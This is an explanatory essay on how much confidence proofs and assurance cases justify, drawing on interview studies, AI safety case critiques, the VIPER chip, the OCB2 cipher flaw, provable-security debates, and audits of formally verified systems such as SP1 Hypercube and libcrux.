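For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had written, reviewed or assessed assurance cases for real industrial systems. Their most common methods for gaining confidence in a case were peer review, searching for defeaters and comparing the case with a checklist. They preferred qualitative methods and had doubts about numerical ones. They also complained of extra work, poor guidance and results that were subjective or hard to interpret. The researchers recruited through their own professional networks, so we can't tell from the interviews how common each method is across industry.

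How well these methods would deal with a theorem depends on who uses them. A peer reviewer who knows the system may ask whether the assumptions hold, while one who knows only the mathematics may check only the derivation. Experts also disagree about how much confidence an answered objection, or defeater, should add. Diemert and colleagues describe one view on which refuting a defeater only restores the confidence the argument had before, and another on which it adds confidence. One scheme of the second kind reports the number of defeaters resolved out of the number raised. Under such a scheme, the example company could list ten possible mistakes in the derivation, rule them all out and report ten out of ten without asking about its graders.

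Writing a safety case can also make people more careful. Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine practitioners and researchers for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* One safety analyst said that documenting an argument prompts the thought, "That's the assumption. But do we have evidence that it is true?" Others worried that manufacturers might leave out awkward aspects of safety because of confirmation bias or a conflict of interest. Seven of the nine recommended a stronger analysis process that involves more people, including external reviewers.

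A regulator's confidence depends on more than the argument. *Gaining Confidence in Goal-based Safety Cases* lists the novelty of the approach, the experience of the people involved and the scale of the system among the other factors, and notes that they often remain implicit. Novelty could make a regulator more cautious, since one who has never seen a theorem about AI training in a safety case may trust it less than the developer does.

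### Would a formal argument be easier to judge?

Some researchers want to formalise the safety argument itself, by expressing the reasoning that connects all its claims in formal logic so that a computer can check it. The company instead uses a theorem about a training method as evidence for one claim in its safety case.

Rushby's argument for using computers to check the logic in safety cases starts from doubts about human reviewers. Suppose a small change made a sound safety case for a real system unsound. Rushby asks how confident anyone could be that a reviewer would notice the change in such a large document. If a computer checked the parts that are simple logic, experts would have more time for the parts that need judgement.

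Rushby's example is a control system with three hazards. Under one rule, the system is safe if the safety claim is appropriate and the system handles every hazard. Under another, the three hazards are the only ones if the document describing the hazard analysis is good. A computer cannot tell whether the document is good, so reviewers read it and, if satisfied, add a statement that it is. PVS, a program for checking proofs, verified the whole argument in seconds. It also listed every such statement on which the conclusion depended, so people could see which judgements they were relying on.

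In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon surveyed twenty papers that proposed formalising safety or security arguments and found no substantial evidence of benefit in any of them. Six of the papers claimed or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence. Graydon objects that a computer can detect only flaws of form. For example, given that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank, a program will validly conclude that the Desert Bank is next to a river, because it cannot detect that "bank" has two meanings.

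Most failures in real safety arguments seem to be ones that a computer would miss. Graydon cites a review by Greenwell and colleagues that found 45 fallacies in three safety arguments. The most common, using the wrong reasons to support a claim, appeared 16 times, and none of the types was strictly formal. According to Graydon, it is still unknown whether human reviewers miss formal fallacies. Formalisation might also do harm, because managers and safety assessors who cannot read logic could no longer follow the argument. Graydon proposes measuring this by comparing how quickly and how well people understand formal and informal versions of the same argument.

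The evidence favors Graydon's position, although three arguments are a small sample. Rushby also claims less than some others in the survey. Graydon credits only Rushby with acknowledging that the benefits are a hypothesis for experiments to test.

The survey excluded papers about proofs used as evidence, so it does not measure how much those proofs help or mislead. But citing a theorem can involve the same fallacies. A company that stopped training early but cites a theorem about fully trained systems is using the wrong reason for its claim. If "error" means a wrong answer in the theorem and a harmful action in the safety case, the argument uses one word in two senses, as the Desert Bank argument does.

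### "Paper safety" in AI

Feakins and colleagues fear that AI safety cases could become what engineers call "paper safety", documents that rubber-stamp a decision. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash would not be enough. They think AI safety cases rely too much on the equivalent of test flights. They relate this worry to an objection by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

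Defenders of AI safety cases have several replies to Feakins and colleagues, who themselves concede that researchers in the field do not aim to produce rubber stamps and that their evaluation methods are rigorous. Feakins and colleagues also point out that AI developers already publish evaluations and descriptions of risks, which could be the start of a hazard log, the running list of dangers that engineers in older industries keep. The safety case sketch based on debate fits their criticism less well than most, because its central argument concerns how developers train the system. It also differs from a rubber stamp in leaving evidence boxes blank where evidence is missing.

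These replies are stronger for published sketches than for a safety case that a product launch depends on. Researchers can leave part of the argument blank and call it an open problem, but a company that does so may have to delay its release, which gives it a reason to fill the gap with a theorem.

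## What happened when proofs were sold or standardised as assurance?

Buyers and official bodies relied on proofs about computing products long before anyone wrote a safety case for AI. In the 1980s a British government laboratory designed a microprocessor called VIPER, and its backers marketed it as proved correct. In 2009 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) included an encryption method called OCB2 in a standard, five years after its inventor published a proof of its security. Both claims failed under close reading, but for different reasons.

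### VIPER

The Ministry of Defence's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE) in Malvern developed the VIPER microprocessor. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie explains in *Knowing Machines* that other microprocessors of the time were too complex to test exhaustively, so nobody could rule out an undetected design bug. RSRE set out to specify mathematically what its chip should do and to prove that the detailed design did it. To make this possible, the designers kept VIPER simple, with few instructions and no ordinary interrupts, and made it stop whenever it detected an error. According to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, a defence minister expected critical military equipment to use VIPER from the early 1990s.

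RSRE described the chip at four levels of detail. The top level specifies what each instruction does to memory and to the registers a programmer can see. The major-state level splits each instruction into a sequence of events, such as fetching the instruction and reading from memory. The block level describes the chip's main units and how they connect, and the lowest level describes the logic gates. If each level correctly implements the one above it, the gates implement the top-level specification.

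RSRE hired Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge to prove the upper links with HOL, a program for constructing and checking proofs. Cohn described the work in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*. Brock and Hunt later reviewed the whole chain for NASA in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991). The table combines the two accounts.

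| Link | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Top level to major state | Machine-checked proof | Complete, after corrections to the model |
| Top level to block level | Machine-checked analysis | Final comparison never completed |
| Block level to gates | Simulation with over 6,000 input patterns | No proof that the patterns cover every case |
| Gates to physical chip | Ordinary engineering and testing | Outside the scope of any proof |

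The completed proof took six months and more than a million elementary steps of inference. It exposed errors in RSRE's model that an earlier proof by hand had missed. For example, the model checked whether the previous instruction was legal instead of the one just fetched. The manufactured chips did not have these errors, apparently because the manufacturers worked from different design documents. But the proof established little about the chip's calculations. Both levels represent the arithmetic unit by the same formula, so Cohn could prove that they matched without working out what the formula computes.

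The block level was harder, because RSRE had specified it partly in diagrams. Cohn had to use some guesswork to translate these into logic, and in a first attempt swapped the names of two lines. The faulty description still gave plausible results, and Cohn found the mistake only later, through an unsystematic inspection.

Cohn then worked out what the block model does for every type of instruction, but did not take the remaining step of proving that these results agree with the top-level specification. Resources were limited, and nobody had developed the theory of bit strings that HOL would have needed. The missing step looks easy for addition, where one level keeps the lowest 32 bits of a 34-bit sum and the other keeps the lowest 32 bits of a 33-bit sum. In other cases it was far less clear that the two levels agreed.

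Even for the finished part of this analysis, Cohn had to assume that nobody resets the chip in the middle of an instruction and that the chip never times out while waiting for its memory. The top-level specification covers neither event, so a complete proof would not have shown that VIPER handles them properly. Brock and Hunt count resets and timeouts among the chip's important safety features.

### From brochures to a lawsuit

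Cohn quotes two claims from promotional material. One was that VIPER had a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms to it". It appeared in material from Charter Technologies, which sold development tools for VIPER, and on the registration form for a symposium at RSRE. The other was that the gate-level design had been proven to meet the specification, although Cohn knew of no formal proof at or near that level. Brock and Hunt found much the same statement in a 1987 technical paper by two of the designers, so marketing staff were not solely responsible.

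Cohn proposed that anyone who calls hardware "verified" should state the level of detail the proof reaches, the features it leaves out, and its working assumptions, especially in informal summaries, where assumptions are easily lost. They should also remember that a proof relates two descriptions. It cannot establish that one of them captures what the designers wanted, or that the other matches the manufactured device. Under these rules, VIPER's sellers could accurately have advertised that a model of how it sequences its instructions had been verified, excluding arithmetic, resets and time-outs, but that claim would have been much less attractive to buyers.

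Brock and Hunt interviewed the designers in 1989 and found further gaps. The arithmetic unit was too large for RSRE's simulation method, so RSRE had simulated 4-bit slices of it and relied on ordinary engineering arguments for the whole. No one had proved that the operation called addition in the specification actually adds integers. Brock and Hunt concluded that claims of formal verification were "unfounded". They accepted that RSRE had verified VIPER in the ordinary engineering sense, and thought its team had specified the chip more thoroughly than traditional methods would allow.

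John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, answered in a foreword to the review. He agreed that the proof was incomplete where it concerned the meaning of computer arithmetic, and that strict mathematics could not prove any physical device correct. But the team based its confidence in the design on careful informal argument, simulation and tests of real chips. RSRE had also repeated the gate-level check on a newer version of VIPER with a better tool, which covered everything except some comparison circuits.

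By then VIPER's first commercial user, Teknis of Adelaide, was threatening to sue both the ministry and Charter for misrepresentation, according to a press report circulated by Windley (1990). Teknis was developing a control system for railway signals and crossings. Charter also sued the ministry, which denied the company's allegations. Charter ceased trading on 2 May 1991, and its managing director blamed losses on VIPER and the ministry's refusal to renew other contracts. MacKenzie (2006), in *Computers and the Sociology of Mathematical Proof*, cites a message of 5 June 1991 titled "VIPER Lawsuit withdrawn", so the case produced no ruling on what a seller may call proved.

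Parliament did not settle the matter either. In May 1991 the MP Tam Dalyell asked whether the ministry would accept full responsibility for any injury or death caused by errors in VIPER's design (Hansard, 1991). When Dalyell raised the subject again in June, a minister had nothing to add to an earlier answer (Hansard, *Viper microprocessor*, 1991).

MacKenzie (1991) concluded in the *Nature* article *The fangs of the VIPER* that the controversy revealed a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof". RSRE did describe its simulation method as formal proof, whereas Cohn reserved the word for a sequence of valid inference steps. But the advertised claim fails under either meaning, because RSRE never showed that its simulations covered every case.

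### OCB2

A block cipher uses a secret key to scramble a fixed-size block of data, often 128 bits. OCB2 applies a block cipher to longer messages, and is meant to stop outsiders from reading a message and let the receiver detect any change to it. To detect changes, the receiver recomputes a short tag that the sender attached and compares the two. Phillip Rogaway published OCB2 with a security proof in 2004, and ISO/IEC (2009) made it one of six methods in the standard for authenticated encryption.

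If OCB2 encrypted every block in the same way, identical blocks would look identical to an eavesdropper. It therefore combines each block M with a secret mask Δ, which depends on the block's position. Let E be the block cipher with its secret key, and let ⊕ stand for adding two strings bit by bit without carrying, so that any string added to itself cancels out. OCB2 uses the mask in two ways:

XEX: Δ ⊕ E(Δ ⊕ M)

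XE: E(Δ ⊕ M)

The building block XEX* combines XE and XEX. Rogaway's theorem about XEX* requires that nobody uses both with the same mask. If an attacker obtained both outputs for the same M and added them together, everything would cancel except the mask Δ, which is supposed to stay secret.

OCB2 uses XE for the last block of a message and XEX for the earlier ones. A sender never uses the same mask with both, because each position has its own mask and each message has a fresh set. But an attacker can send the receiver a forged message that reuses an old set and has a different length. Suppose the sender encrypts two blocks and the attacker then submits a forgery of one block. The first block is now also the last, so the receiver uses XE with a mask that the sender used with XEX, a case the proof failed to cover.

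Minematsu, one of the two researchers who discovered the flaw, outlines the smallest attack in slides. Position 1 uses the mask 2L and position 2 uses 4L, where L is secret. The tag of a one-block message uses the mask 2L ⊕ 4L. OCB2 encodes the length of a full block as a publicly known block, ℓ.

1. The attacker gets the sender to encrypt a message whose first block is ℓ and whose second block, M₂, the attacker knows. The encrypted blocks are C₁ = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ ℓ) and C₂ = M₂ ⊕ E(4L ⊕ ℓ).
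2. The attacker sends the receiver the single block C₁ ⊕ ℓ. The receiver decrypts a last block by adding E(2L ⊕ ℓ), which leaves 2L ⊕ ℓ.
3. To check the tag, the receiver adds the tag mask and applies E. Since 2L cancels out, the result is E(4L ⊕ ℓ). The attacker can calculate this as M₂ ⊕ C₂, and so can attach the correct tag.

The receiver accepts a message that the sender never wrote, even though the attacker doesn't know the key. Random testing would almost never have revealed the problem, because a random 128-bit block has a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of equalling ℓ.

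Inoue and Minematsu (2018) published the first attacks on OCB2 that October, in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*. They noted that people had widely believed OCB2 to be secure because of its proofs. They had been rereading those proofs for educational purposes, and when they noticed a small flaw they first tried to fix it, since they also thought the design was sound. Within three weeks, other researchers had worked out how to recover the contents of encrypted messages. Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019) combined the results in a paper also called *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, which shows how to forge arbitrary messages and how to repair OCB2.

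The flaw had gone unnoticed for about 14 years, nine of them after OCB2 became part of the standard. In January 2019 the responsible committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019), announced that OCB2 was seriously flawed and should no longer be used. ISO withdrew the 2009 edition in November 2020, and ISO/IEC (2020) left OCB2 out of the new one. The attacks do not work on the related methods OCB1 and OCB3. However, *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces* (2024) describes a smaller flaw in OCB3's proof, which also came from an implicit condition.

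### The dispute over "provable security"

Cryptographers were already arguing about proofs when OCB2 appeared. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), Koblitz and Menezes argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics often makes cryptography papers confusing and misleading. A security proof usually shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. Like the theorem about the example company's AI system, it provides assurance only under certain conditions. The problem has to be hard, and the formal definition of an attack has to cover what real attackers do.

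Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, look back on fifteen years of this work. They think the word "proof" creates false confidence because it suggests to outsiders both complete certainty and something so technical that only specialists would try to read it, so people stop asking questions. They prefer "argument". They also list ten faulty proofs for major schemes, including one for the public-key encryption method OAEP, whose error went unnoticed for seven years. They partly blame conference deadlines and the habit of putting proofs in appendices that reviewers are not expected to read.

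A correct proof can also give too weak a guarantee to be useful. If a proof shows only that breaking a scheme takes at least 2⁻⁴⁰ times as much work as solving the hard problem, and that problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps, then the proof guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2⁴⁰ steps, which ordinary computers can perform. For one theorem behind lattice-based encryption, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers, Koblitz and Menezes report a gap of 2⁵⁰⁴ at realistic settings. The theorem is still true, but with a gap that large it gives no useful lower bound on how long an attack would take in practice.

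Idealised models cause a different problem, which Koblitz and Menezes illustrate with Bluetooth. When two devices pair, each sends the other a point on a curve. Both then display a six-digit number calculated from the exchange, and their owner checks that the numbers match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that this procedure is secure. He treated the points as abstract objects and calculated the number from each whole point, but real devices used only the x-coordinates. In 2018 Biham and Neumann exploited the difference. An attacker between the two devices replaces both y-coordinates with zero, the displayed numbers still match, and a quarter of the time both devices end up with a key that the attacker knows.

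Defenders of provable security reply that working without proofs is worse, because designers can then check a scheme only against attacks that somebody has thought of. Oded Goldreich, Jonathan Katz and Lindell credit rigorous proof with turning cryptography from an art into a science. Lindell wrote the Bluetooth proof partly because researchers had often found holes in similar unproven schemes, sometimes many years after their release. Katz called it "snobbery at its purest" to reject cryptographic proofs because they fall short of pure mathematics.

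Koblitz and Menezes agree with Katz on that point, and deny Goldreich's charge that they don't believe in scientific progress. They accept that proofs rule out some kinds of attack, so that testers can concentrate on others, that proofs make designers state things precisely, and that a failed attempt at a proof sometimes reveals a weakness. But their examples of faulty proofs cannot show whether schemes with proofs fail more or less often than schemes without them. OCB2 could count in the defenders' favour, since its proof gave Inoue and Minematsu an exact condition to check.

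### The HMAC argument

The sharpest exchange concerned HMAC, a widely used method for checking that a message came from somebody who knows a shared key. It is built from a hash function, which condenses a message into a short string. In 2006 Mihir Bellare proved that NMAC, a close relative of HMAC, is secure if someone who doesn't know the key cannot tell the small function at the core of the hash from a random one. To get a number from the theorem, Bellare assumed that the best attack on the core function is to guess its key. For SHA-1, a common hash function at the time, and messages of up to about a million blocks, this implied that NMAC was secure for roughly 2⁶⁰ queries.

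Koblitz and Menezes objected to the number of queries claimed. Bellare's proof converts any attacker on NMAC into an attacker on the core function, but the second attacker needs a particular pair of messages that exists but that nobody knows a practical way to find. Koblitz and Menezes argued that if the proof can use information that nobody can find, the assumption about the core function must also cover attackers who are given such information. Those attackers can do much better than guessing the key. For instance, there must be some input for which the fifth bit of the output is 1 for the most keys. An attacker who is told that input can use it to distinguish the function from a random one. If the assumption covers such attackers, the theorem guarantees security for at most 2³⁰ queries, about a billion times fewer than claimed.

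*The HMAC brawl*, a set of slides by Bernstein (2012), traces what followed. Koblitz and Menezes had called the problem a "fundamental flaw" in the proof, and Bellare objected to the word. Lindell insisted that there was "NO FLAW here whatsoever", because the proof used the non-uniform model, a standard framework that allows attackers to have information nobody can find. Katz was concerned that Menezes had been invited to speak on these criticisms at Eurocrypt, a major conference. Within a month Koblitz and Menezes had changed "flaw" to "defect" and were criticising the result "from a practice-oriented standpoint".

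The defenders' best argument is that the non-uniform model gives the attacker more power, so a proof in that model establishes more. Koblitz and Menezes answer that the proof also needs a stronger assumption. A cryptographer can no longer support the assumption by pointing out that all known attacks are slow, because it now covers attacks that nobody could ever find.

Lindell was right that the derivation contained no error, but it did not support the figure of 2⁶⁰, as Koblitz and Menezes argued. Bernstein agrees that Bellare's assumption is false in the theorem's own framework, and adds that, by the same standard, an algorithm exists that finds a key for AES, the most widely used block cipher, in about 2⁸⁵ steps, although guessing would take about 2¹²⁸. Bernstein concludes that the standard measure of security is a very poor guide to real attacks, but counting only known algorithms would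 invalidate Bellare's proof and many others.

The dispute was about how much confidence the theorem justified and who could be expected to know this. It didn't give anyone a way to break HMAC. Bellare told Koblitz that he had "no idea" anyone unfamiliar with the convention would read the paper. But an engineer choosing a security method might well have read the figure without knowing the convention behind it.

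### A narrow proof and a wrong one

In both VIPER and OCB2, most of the people who relied on the proof did not understand it, and the problems came to light because somebody read the details. The two cases needed different precautions. Cohn's completed proof for VIPER was correct and Cohn published its limits, so checking the logic again would not have helped Charter's customers. They needed an accurate description of what the proof covered. In OCB2 the error was in the derivation, so the standards committee could have printed every assumption and still approved a broken method.

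The error in OCB2's proof resembles a failed applicability claim, because Rogaway applied a sound theorem about XEX* to a construction that did not always meet the theorem's condition. But this step was inside a published proof, and readers assumed that somebody had checked it. Fourteen years without a reported error were weak evidence that the proof was right, since nobody knows how many people read it carefully in that time.

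The harm was not proportional to the exaggeration. VIPER's backers claimed far more than anyone had proved, yet neither Cohn nor Brock and Hunt reported a design error in the chips themselves. OCB2 had a complete published proof but turned out to be insecure. A computer check of every step could have caught the mistake in OCB2's proof, but it could not have corrected the claims about VIPER, because a computer had already checked the finished part of VIPER's proof.

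## How can a machine-checked proof be correct and still mislead?

A proof checker confirms only that a theorem follows from its assumptions, so a proof it accepts can still mislead people about the real system. The sellers of the VIPER microprocessor claimed far more than a computer had checked, and developers have since made similar mistakes even when they published all their proofs.

### The 62 instructions of SP1 Hypercube

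SP1 Hypercube, made by Succinct, runs a program and produces a short certificate that the program ran correctly. Others can check the certificate without running the program again. This is useful for blockchains, where many computers would otherwise repeat the same work.

In October 2025 Succinct announced that it and another company, Nethermind, had verified "the entire core" of the system in the proof checker Lean. Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* lists 62 instructions that the work covered. These are simple operations, such as adding two numbers, defined by RISC-V, an open standard for processors.

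Each time a program executes an instruction, SP1 Hypercube records it as a row of numbers that must satisfy a set of equations. The equations need to be strict enough that nobody can obtain a certificate for a wrong calculation, which engineers call soundness, and loose enough that every correct calculation can be certified, which they call completeness.

The theorem about addition is typical. It assumes that a row satisfies the equations for addition, records a real instruction rather than padding, and has entries that match the machine's state before the instruction runs. It concludes that the machine ends in exactly the state the RISC-V standard requires. This is a soundness theorem, because it covers only rows that satisfy the equations.

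In May 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, which had helped pay for the work, published a review of it. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, found complete, correct proofs for 51 of the 62 instructions. The table shows what was wrong with the other 11.

| Problem | Instructions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| An assumption excludes valid inputs | JALR | 1 |
| Two assumptions contradict each other | SLTI | 1 |
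| Wrong specification and unfinished proof | LH, LHU, LW, LWU | 4 |
| Unfinished proof | LB, LBU | 2 |
| No theorem | LUI, AUIPC, LD | 3 |

### An assumption that excluded the failures

JALR makes the processor jump to another part of the program. The processor calculates the address by adding a fixed offset to a number stored in a register, then subtracting 1 if the sum is odd. SP1 Hypercube left out the subtraction. It also required the sum to be divisible by 4, because each instruction takes up four bytes.

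Suppose the register contains 1000 and the offset is 1, so the sum is 1001. Under the RISC-V standard, the processor should subtract 1 and jump to 1000, which is a valid address. SP1 Hypercube kept 1001, which failed the divisibility check, and the program that produces certificates crashed.

The theorem about JALR assumed that the sum was divisible by 4, so it did not apply to 1001. A sum divisible by 4 is even, so there is nothing to subtract. The theorem therefore compared SP1 Hypercube with the standard only on inputs where the missing step makes no difference.

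Proving the assumption would not have exposed the fault either. According to a comment in the code, the assumption follows from the equations in a newer version of the system. That is plausible, since the equations Gunton examined reject any row whose sum is not divisible by 4. But a soundness theorem covers only rows that the equations accept, and the fault was that they rejected a row they should have accepted. This made the system incomplete, but nobody had set out to prove completeness, so Gunton treats the JALR fault as outside the scope of the verification.

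A standard set of RISC-V tests revealed the fault, and Succinct fixed it in the next release. Compilers almost never produce such jumps, so few users would have encountered it by accident, but an attacker might have used one to disrupt the service.

The theorems for seven other jump and branch instructions also assume an address divisible by 4. According to Gunton, this is harmless because it excludes no program whose behaviour the relevant part of the standard defines. A reader has to know how RISC-V calculates the address for each instruction to tell the harmless assumption from the harmful one.

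A long list of assumptions is not always a bad sign. For example, the developers assumed that a check on memory permissions always succeeds. The standard implies this for a system as simple as SP1 Hypercube, but Lean could not evaluate the check because it contains a loop that was too long.

### Contradictory assumptions

SLTI tests whether a number in a register is less than a constant. SP1 Hypercube uses the same equations for SLTI and several similar instructions, and one entry in each row helps distinguish them. The theorem about SLTI correctly assumed that this entry is 1, but a copying mistake added an assumption from the theorem about SLTU that the entry is 0.

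No row can satisfy both assumptions, so the theorem is vacuously true and applies to no real case. Lean accepted the proof because in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. The developers could have used the same two assumptions to prove that SP1 Hypercube always gets SLTI wrong. In the earlier notation for confidence in a proof, P(H) is 0, so the theorem adds nothing to P(S).

SP1 Hypercube already handled SLTI correctly, and the intended theorem was easy to prove once the reviewers removed the extra assumption. The developers could have noticed the problem by looking for one row that satisfies every assumption. That test would not have exposed the fault in JALR, because ordinary jumps satisfy all the assumptions of its theorem.

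### Wrong specifications and missing proofs

LH loads two bytes from memory and LW loads four, but the theorems about them used a specification for loading one byte. If the two bytes are 2 and 1, LH should return 2 + 1 × 256 = 258, but a one-byte load returns 2. The theorems about LHU and LWU, which treat the sign of the number differently, had the same defect.

These proofs were also unfinished. Lean lets users write "sorry" in place of a missing step and continue as if they had proved it. All six theorems about loading relied on a "sorry". Trying to complete the proof for LH would probably have revealed the wrong specification, because equations that load two bytes correctly will usually disagree with a one-byte load. For LUI, AUIPC and LD, the developers prepared the equations but never stated a theorem.

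The total of 51 hides uneven coverage. Gunton counted complete, correct proofs for 40 of the 41 arithmetic and logic instructions, 7 of the 10 that mostly control jumps, and 4 of the 11 that use memory. None of the seven instructions that load data from memory had one. The proofs covered 82% of the list, but almost every useful program loads data and so depended on at least one instruction without an adequate proof.

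### What Succinct disclosed

Succinct published its proofs, and Gunton credits it with stating its assumptions explicitly in the announcement. These included the correctness of Lean itself, of the program that translated the equations into Lean, and of the mechanism that connects the different sets of equations. Succinct also wrote that it had not yet proved anything about memory consistency. It explained in a technical passage that the proofs start from rows that satisfy the equations. A specialist could work out from this that the proofs concerned only soundness.

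But Succinct used the broader word "correctness" and did not mention the assumption about JALR. Gunton concludes that the announcement contained significant misleading statements, partly because Succinct simplified the results for a general audience and partly because the proofs contained mistakes. A list of assumptions could not have warned readers about a mistake the developers had not noticed, such as the contradiction in the SLTI theorem.

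Succinct's launch announcement, *SP1 Hypercube Is Now Live on Mainnet*, leaves out the caveats. It advertises "complete formal verification of all core RISC-V constraints" and repeats the figure of 62. It also says an earlier version of SP1 had secured over $3 billion, so people relying on such claims could have lost a lot of money.

Succinct has since produced a new set of proofs, described in *SP1 Lean*, an entry in Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean projects. The soundness proofs no longer contain unfinished steps. The developers have also begun to prove completeness but have five proofs left to finish, and they say the work does not yet cover the whole system. A completeness theorem for JALR would have to handle sums like 1001, unless an assumption again excluded them.

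### The verification boundary in libcrux

A verification boundary separates what developers have proved from what they trust without proof. Most of the gaps in SP1 Hypercube were in the part that Succinct had described as proved. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped formal verification in Cryspen's cryptographic libraries libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine of these were outside the boundary, in unverified code, and four were in verified specifications and proofs.

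Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), a post from Kobeissi's firm, explains several of the faults in unverified code. One library had to give each encrypted message a unique number, but it stored the count in only 32 bits. After about 4.3 billion messages, the count would silently return to zero, which could let an attacker recover message contents. In another case, a verified function correctly returned an error when it received a corrupted message, but the unverified code around it handled the error by crashing the program.

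A small piece of unverified code can spoil the output of verified code. According to GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025), the libcrux library used an unverified substitute for a built-in operation on processors that lacked it. The substitute gave wrong results, so the library generated incorrect shared keys and invalid signatures.

The four faults in specifications and proofs are more surprising. One concerns ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that should resist quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3328 into a few bits and later expands them again. To expand a 4-bit number x, the standard requires 3329x/16, rounded to the nearest whole number. A program can calculate this by adding half of 16 before dividing and then rounding down:

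(3329x + 8) / 16.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) shows that Cryspen's specification added 1664 instead of 8. The number 1664, which is half of 3329 rounded down, is correct for compression, but somebody had apparently copied it to the wrong place. For x = 0, the specification gives 104 instead of 0.

Cryspen's actual code gives 0. The code and the specification disagree, so no proof can show that one meets the other, and an attempt to check such a proof would have exposed the mistake. Symbolic Software argues instead that a finished proof would only have shown that the code met the wrong specification. The mistake survived because the project's settings made the proof checker accept that part of the library without proof.

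The same thing happened with the false claim that 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4095, fit into a single bit. Cryspen's proof relied on this claim. The checker skipped this part by default because its proofs were slow, and Symbolic Software found no automated test in the project that turned them on. Cryspen's documentation still listed the part as verified for correctness.

Kobeissi sorts the thirteen vulnerabilities into five types of boundary failure. The table follows the account in Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*.

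| Where the failure occurs | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Operations specific to one kind of processor | They behave differently from the model in the proof |
| Code that uses verified functions | It omits a required check or mishandles an error |
| The scope of the specification | It leaves out something that real uses require |
| Code that joins verified functions together | It does things in the wrong order or uses the wrong variable |
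| The specifications and proofs themselves | They contain mistakes, often because nobody ran the checker |

Running the checker on every existing proof would help only with the last type. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026), a follow-up study, shows in five demonstrations that security properties can also get lost when Cryspen's tools translate code into the proof checker's language.

Kobeissi uses "verification theatre" for the gap between what developers say they have verified and what they have verified, whether or not they intend to deceive. Kobeissi found the same five types of failure in verified code from Amazon, but Amazon managed them differently. According to Red Sky Alliance, Amazon says it has verified only parts of its libraries, reruns the proofs whenever the code changes, and records what it has verified on which processors. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody*, a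 paper about Amazon's library, reports proofs for two named algorithms and makes no claim about the rest.

### Cryspen's reply

*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), published on 12 February 2026 by Cryspen's chief research scientist, responds to the first of Kobeissi's posts. Bhargavan points out that libcrux is a young library that Cryspen has not fully verified, and that its documentation records which parts have proofs. Bhargavan adds that developers of verified libraries have repeatedly found bugs in the unverified parts, so manual review and testing are still essential, but that "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

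Symbolic Software responded by citing three of the four faults in specifications and proofs. In two, the code was right and the specification was wrong, and the third was a mistake in a proof. Bhargavan's statement still holds if it refers only to the code that users run. But nobody can credit the proofs with keeping this code free of bugs if the checker never ran them. Bhargavan also wrote that every change must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, which is hard to reconcile with settings that skip the slow proofs.

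Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, sells audits of cryptographic software and has released a competitor to hpke-rs, so it may gain customers if people lose trust in Cryspen. However, anyone can check the main findings without trusting Kobeissi, because the code is public. Cryspen's security advisory, reproduced by GCVE (2026), also credits him as the first to report two of the faults Cryspen fixed.

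### Does verification reduce bugs?

Despite these cases, Kobeissi thinks formal verification has value, and two older studies that recorded where bugs occurred give good reasons to agree.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested eleven compilers, programs that translate source code into processor instructions. They generated random C programs with their tool, Csmith, then compiled each one with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two major open-source compilers.

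Yang and colleagues tested eleven compilers, including CompCert, whose developers had proved much of it correct. They found six bugs in CompCert's unverified first stage that made it silently produce wrong code. Two more arose because its model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number. In about six years of processor time, they found no wrong-code bugs in its verified middle stage, which rearranges programs to make them faster, while every other compiler they tested had bugs in that stage. CompCert was also simpler than GCC or LLVM, so the proofs may not deserve all the credit. Its main developer evidently thought the proofs were worthwhile, and extended them to more of the first stage, partly in response to these bug reports.

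Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that store copies of data on several computers. The developers had verified the protocols, the rules that keep the copies consistent. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, the disk and users | 11 |
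| Specifications | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

Many of these bugs came from false assumptions about the environment around the verified code. One system's developers, for example, assumed a reliable network but sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. An especially serious bug in the tools made the build tool report that verification had succeeded if the program that searched for proofs crashed, even when the code being verified asserted something false.

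For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues reviewed a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without such proofs and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing bug totals, because the verified systems were research prototypes with far fewer features and users. Still, protocols are hard to program correctly, and a long search aimed partly at protocol bugs found none of them in the verified systems.

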